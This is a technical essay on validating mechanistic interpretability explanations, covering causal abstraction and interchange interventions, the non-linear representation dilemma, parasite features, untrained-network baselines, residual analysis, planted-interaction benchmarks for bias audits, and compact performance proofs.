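*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. In this framework, called causal abstraction, a network implements the algorithm if matching changes to the network and the algorithm have matching effects. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces a variable's value in one run with its value from another.

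Take a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". One algorithm computes L (whether the first pair matches) and R (whether the second pair matches), then answers yes if L and R are equal. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, such as A A B C. L is true and R is false, so the answer is no.
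2. Run both on a source input, such as D E F F, for which L is false.
3. Put the source's value of L into the algorithm's base run. L and R are now both false, so the answer changes to yes.
4. In the network's base run, replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds L with its value from the source run. The network passes if its answer also changes to yes.

A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that it passes. Mueller and colleagues used this kind of test to search for a carry in language models, and InterpBench's models are trained to pass it.

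A network may spread L over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that translates the activation h into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and translate back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ by gradient descent to pass as many tests as possible, usually restricting it to rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no set of individual neurons matched L and R, but the algorithm matched after a rotation.

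### A map for every algorithm

If φ may be any invertible function, the test loses its force. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
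- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to make room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The match holds for all swaps between runs on real inputs. It is possible because swaps create combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two bits. The proposed algorithm first computes v = x₁ AND x₂, then outputs 1 if at least one bit is on and v is 0. Each input has its own activation, so a map can rewrite that activation as a pair of the value of v and a code for the input. The four ordinary runs give (0, 00), (0, 01), (0, 10) and (1, 11).

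Swapping v between runs also produces (1, 00), (1, 01), (1, 10) and (0, 11), which no input produces without a swap. Nothing determines which activations these four pairs should stand for. We can therefore choose a map that sends the first three to activations for which the network outputs 0, and the last to one for which it outputs 1. Those are the outputs the algorithm requires, so every test succeeds, even if the network never computes AND.

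The theorem only establishes that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for a small network on the same-different task and for the Pythia language models on indirect object identification. For the language models, the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which a sentence repeats its two names. With non-linear maps, untrained versions of the small network passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and untrained language models passed 100 per cent. These untrained models cannot do their tasks, so the map itself must be supplying the missing computation. The result therefore goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do its task.

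Restricting φ to rotations gave more informative results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, accuracy under a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own ability did, whereas accuracy under an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect throughout. In the small network, L and R were much harder to manipulate with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier layers, but non-linear maps worked about equally well in every layer.

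### Several algorithms in one network

Even simple maps can fit more than one algorithm to the same network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one bit is on, but not both" or as "the first is on and the second is off, or the other way round". Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms on the tiny network in which 85 circuits each reproduced the behaviour. They assigned ranges of neuron activations to 0 and 1, and found 159 maps that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. Adding the different readings of the 85 circuits brought the total to 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

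As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four input patterns, so tests on it cannot rule out much. Méloux and colleagues therefore also examined the last layers of a larger network that separates handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. They did not count algorithms for that network.

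Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that lets them do so. But two algorithms that agree on every test so far can still lead to different predictions about new inputs or the effect of further training.

### Restrict, price or generalise

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the construction for XOR, but it also rules out codes such as the onion-like ones in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because researchers may miss a real variable if they restrict the maps too tightly, but with loose restrictions they will find variables whether or not the model uses them.

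Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. Suppose that this neuron reads −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that a separate direction for grammatical number reads −0.5 for any singular subject. The verb is plural if the number reading is above zero. A linear map can pick out the direction halfway between the two. Replacing the value along that direction in a "man" sentence with the value from a "woman" sentence raises both readings by 1. The number reading goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and "is" becomes "are", so gender appears to control the number of the verb.

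In this example, the model's ordinary outputs already contradict the claim, because it writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". A researcher who looked only at the effect of the swap could miss this. The problem also occurs outside invented models. Distributed alignment search with linear maps found such features in two real tasks, agreement and two-digit addition, even though the maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

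A second reply is to count the map as part of the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation by its description length, so a lookup table hidden inside the map φ should add its full length to the total. They also require the explanation to recover what each component does, since "a mathematical function" would otherwise be a valid description of any component. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that penalizing complex maps would be informative, because one- and two-layer maps reached perfect accuracy only later in Pythia's training. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and never settled it.

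The third reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. Geiger and colleagues emphasize this requirement most. They accept that in a minimal sense a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but argue that such a match explains little unless it helps predict unfamiliar cases. For example, a child who truly compares relations between faces should also be able to compare relations between arrows.

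However, they overstate how hard the spurious maps are to learn when they write that even multi-layered networks could not learn them. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the networks failed on only one of the three algorithms, and the maps for the other two were close to perfect. Testing on new inputs is still useful, but a parasite feature might pass the test, because the directions it joins can be present on new sentences too.

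Sun and Toneva compare the activations of two models without naming an algorithm. On indirect object identification, their score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. This comparison can show that an explanation of a small model probably carries over to a larger model in the same family, but it does not identify that explanation, and the similarity measure is itself linear.

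None of these replies is enough by itself to show that an explanation is correct. Researchers also need controls, each of which checks for a particular way a good score can mislead.

### Run the method on an untrained network

An untrained network has learned nothing, so if a method finds an algorithm in one, the algorithm comes from the method. The 100 per cent accuracy on untrained language models is the clearest example. Partly random sparse autoencoders provide the same kind of control for trained ones, and scored nearly as well on some tests.

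On the Othello network, this control gives different results for the two kinds of probe. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' linear probes rose only from 73 per cent of squares with an untrained network to at most 80 per cent with a trained one. The accuracy of probes with a hidden layer rose from 75 to 98 per cent, which is good evidence that training had produced a representation of the board.

The control depends on a good baseline. Nanda and colleagues' probes on an untrained network scored between 34 and 37 per cent, although always answering "empty" would score 53 per cent on Li and colleagues' data, so almost any result looks impressive by comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends a different baseline, the best prediction from a stated set of simple inputs. For Othello, the simple input was where the discs lie. Linear probes for black and white scored 0.001 below this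 baseline, and those for mine and yours scored 0.180 above it. Garg used the same approach to recheck claims that language models represent geography, truth and their users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explains some of the results.

Testing a method on an untrained network cannot expose a mistake that depends on trained weights. A parasite feature, for example, needs a direction that changes the output predictably, and an untrained model may not have one. The method would then fail on the untrained model and still be wrong about the trained one.

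### Find the best explanation the language allows

A low score may come from the language or from the search. Let s be the score of the explanation that the method found, b the best score of any explanation in its language, and c the best possible score in any language. Then

c − s = (c − b) + (b − s).

The first bracket is the loss from misfit, and the second is the loss from a failed search. In the five-bit example we could calculate b exactly. An exact tree exists for the second of the MONK's problems, so b and c are both 100 per cent there. The 18.7 points that the decision-tree program Assistant Professional lost on that problem therefore came entirely from the search.

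The value of c can change as well. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the best possible prediction is known exactly. When the data became noisier, the variance explained by a probe for one internal quantity fell from 64 to 40 per cent. The ceiling, which is the best possible figure, also fell, from 82 to 47 per cent, so the probe's lower score does not by itself show that the representation got worse. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the range between the floor set by the simple inputs and the ceiling before the change, and 82 per cent after it. Garg's ceiling allows any use of the full input, so it corresponds to c and not to b, and it cannot separate misfit from failed search.

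For a large language, b usually cannot be determined. Researchers can sometimes show that the language was adequate by finding a good explanation with extra help, as when supervised probes detected planted features that SAE training had missed. Failing to find one does not show that the language is inadequate, unless the search was exhaustive or someone proves that no good explanation exists. Sutter and colleagues had such a failure with the third algorithm for the same-different task, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, but further experiments indicated that the activations did contain the object and that the map was too small to extract it.

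### Look for structure in the residual

If an explanation has captured everything systematic, what remains should look like noise. Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to the part of a language model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same pieces of text. The error that a linear function could not predict also seemed different from the rest, since it contained fewer features that the SAE had not learned.

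Structure of this sort shows that the explanation is incomplete, but it could come from missing latents, poor training or a misfit. A linear test also fails to detect some misfits. On the 24-hour clock face, an SAE with 24 latents, one active at a time, leaves an error that the time of day determines completely. A linear function of the activation would explain only about 0.6 per cent of that error, because the error reverses direction whenever the time passes from one latent's hour to the next. A simple tiled circle therefore cannot account for the predictable half of the dark matter, though it might contribute to the rest.

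Researchers can also examine the residual in behaviour. On the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues checked whether the board state appears in an earlier layer than the legal moves, as it should if the network works out moves from the board. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared first. Editing the network's represented board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the network may use a simpler shortcut alongside the board. The board explanation had passed its intervention tests, but those tests had not revealed this possibility.

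A small residual is weak reassurance, as the Matching Pursuit SAEs showed on planted data.

### Plant answers from outside the method's own model

A test based on residuals also needs data with known answers, and it is tempting to take these from the method's own model. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this in a benchmark for bias audits. These audits test whether a language model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities predict. Many earlier audits flagged a group if it lay further from the average than either of its identities alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above average on depression. Those audits would flag Muslim women, who lie 5 points from the average, even though the two effects merely add.

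Rahul and colleagues' method, Addis, fits a regression in which each identity has one fixed effect. It then takes the average residual of each group and measures its length:

δ = ‖average of (y − ŷ) over the group‖,

where y is a person's profile of ratings and ŷ is the regression's prediction. For Muslim women in the example, δ is zero.

To test this, Rahul and colleagues started from real ratings of 10,000 imaginary Indian people and removed every interaction. Their main generator adds up the average shift for each of a person's six attributes, then adds that person's leftover variation with a random sign, without using the regression. In 150 such datasets, the older criterion flagged an average of 66.1 false groups out of 738, and Addis flagged 0.09. When the researchers planted interactions, Addis found 84 per cent of them, and the older criterion found 32 per cent after they repaired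 its significance test.

This is a fairer test than one that generates data from the fitted regression, but it is still close to a matched test. The generator also adds one shift per attribute and flips signs at random, as Addis's significance test does. The planted interactions move a whole group's average, which is what δ measures.

Rounding the ratings to whole numbers can make effects interact even when they add on the original scale. Suppose that two identities each raise a rating of 3.0 by 0.3. Either one alone gives 3.3, which rounds to 3, but together they give 3.6, which rounds to 4. On rounded data with no planted interactions, Addis flagged at least one group in 20 per cent of datasets, and the published alternatives did so in 73 to 100 per cent. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on the choice of variables. Tests with an outside generator can reveal this sensitivity,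 but they cannot show which scale the audited model uses internally.

### Cross several generators with several methods

Comparing methods on test data from only one generator can reverse their ranking without anyone noticing. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of the same size in two directions and compared δ with the older criterion, using the same repaired significance test for both. When the interaction pushed a group further along its existing shift, the older criterion found 43 per cent and δ found 38 per cent. When it pushed at a right angle to that shift, the older criterion found none and δ found 53 per cent. The results differ because the older criterion measures distance from the average. If a group is already 5 points away, a push of 1.5 along the shift adds 1.5 to that distance, but the same push at a right angle adds only about 0.2.

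The number of ratings affected also matters. The table compares the recall and precision of Addis and of regressions that test each question separately, both on unrounded ratings.

| Method | Many ratings: recall | Many ratings: precision | One rating: recall | One rating: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 84.4% | 0.99 | 53.1% | 0.98 |
| Separate regressions, robust errors | 75.6% | 0.98 | 97.1% | 0.53 |
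| Separate regressions, classical errors | 77.6% | 0.93 | 99.2% | 0.15 |

Addis measures a single distance across all 82 questions, which dilutes an interaction that affects only one of them. The separate regressions rarely miss such an interaction, but they raise many false alarms. Someone who saw only the first two columns would choose Addis, while an auditor worried about a single sensitive question might prefer the separate regressions and sort through the false alarms.

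Crossing generators with methods shows which conclusions depend on the planted form, but only for forms that some generator includes. It does not show which row or column resembles a real model, so averaging over the whole table would bring back the problem of choosing the shares.

### Weigh length against guaranteed accuracy

All of these controls rely on samples of inputs or on a known answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead turns an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The longest proof runs the network on every input. If the task is to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. An explanation of how the weights pick out the largest number can justify skipping most of these runs. A better explanation allows a shorter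 proof or one that guarantees higher accuracy.

The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The method can therefore reveal both bloat and inaccuracy, because a rule list that amounts to a lookup table saves no work and a short account that ignores much of the network gives only a weak guarantee.

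A good explanation can still yield a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues identify small errors without any pattern as the main obstacle to proving stronger guarantees. Suppose an explanation leaves an error of up to 0.01 in each of 1,000 parts. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.3. A proof that uses no other information about the errors has to allow for a sum of 10, which may be enough to change every answer, so the guarantee could be worthless even if the explanation is nearly right. Even a strong guarantee covers only the behaviour and inputs named in the theorem.
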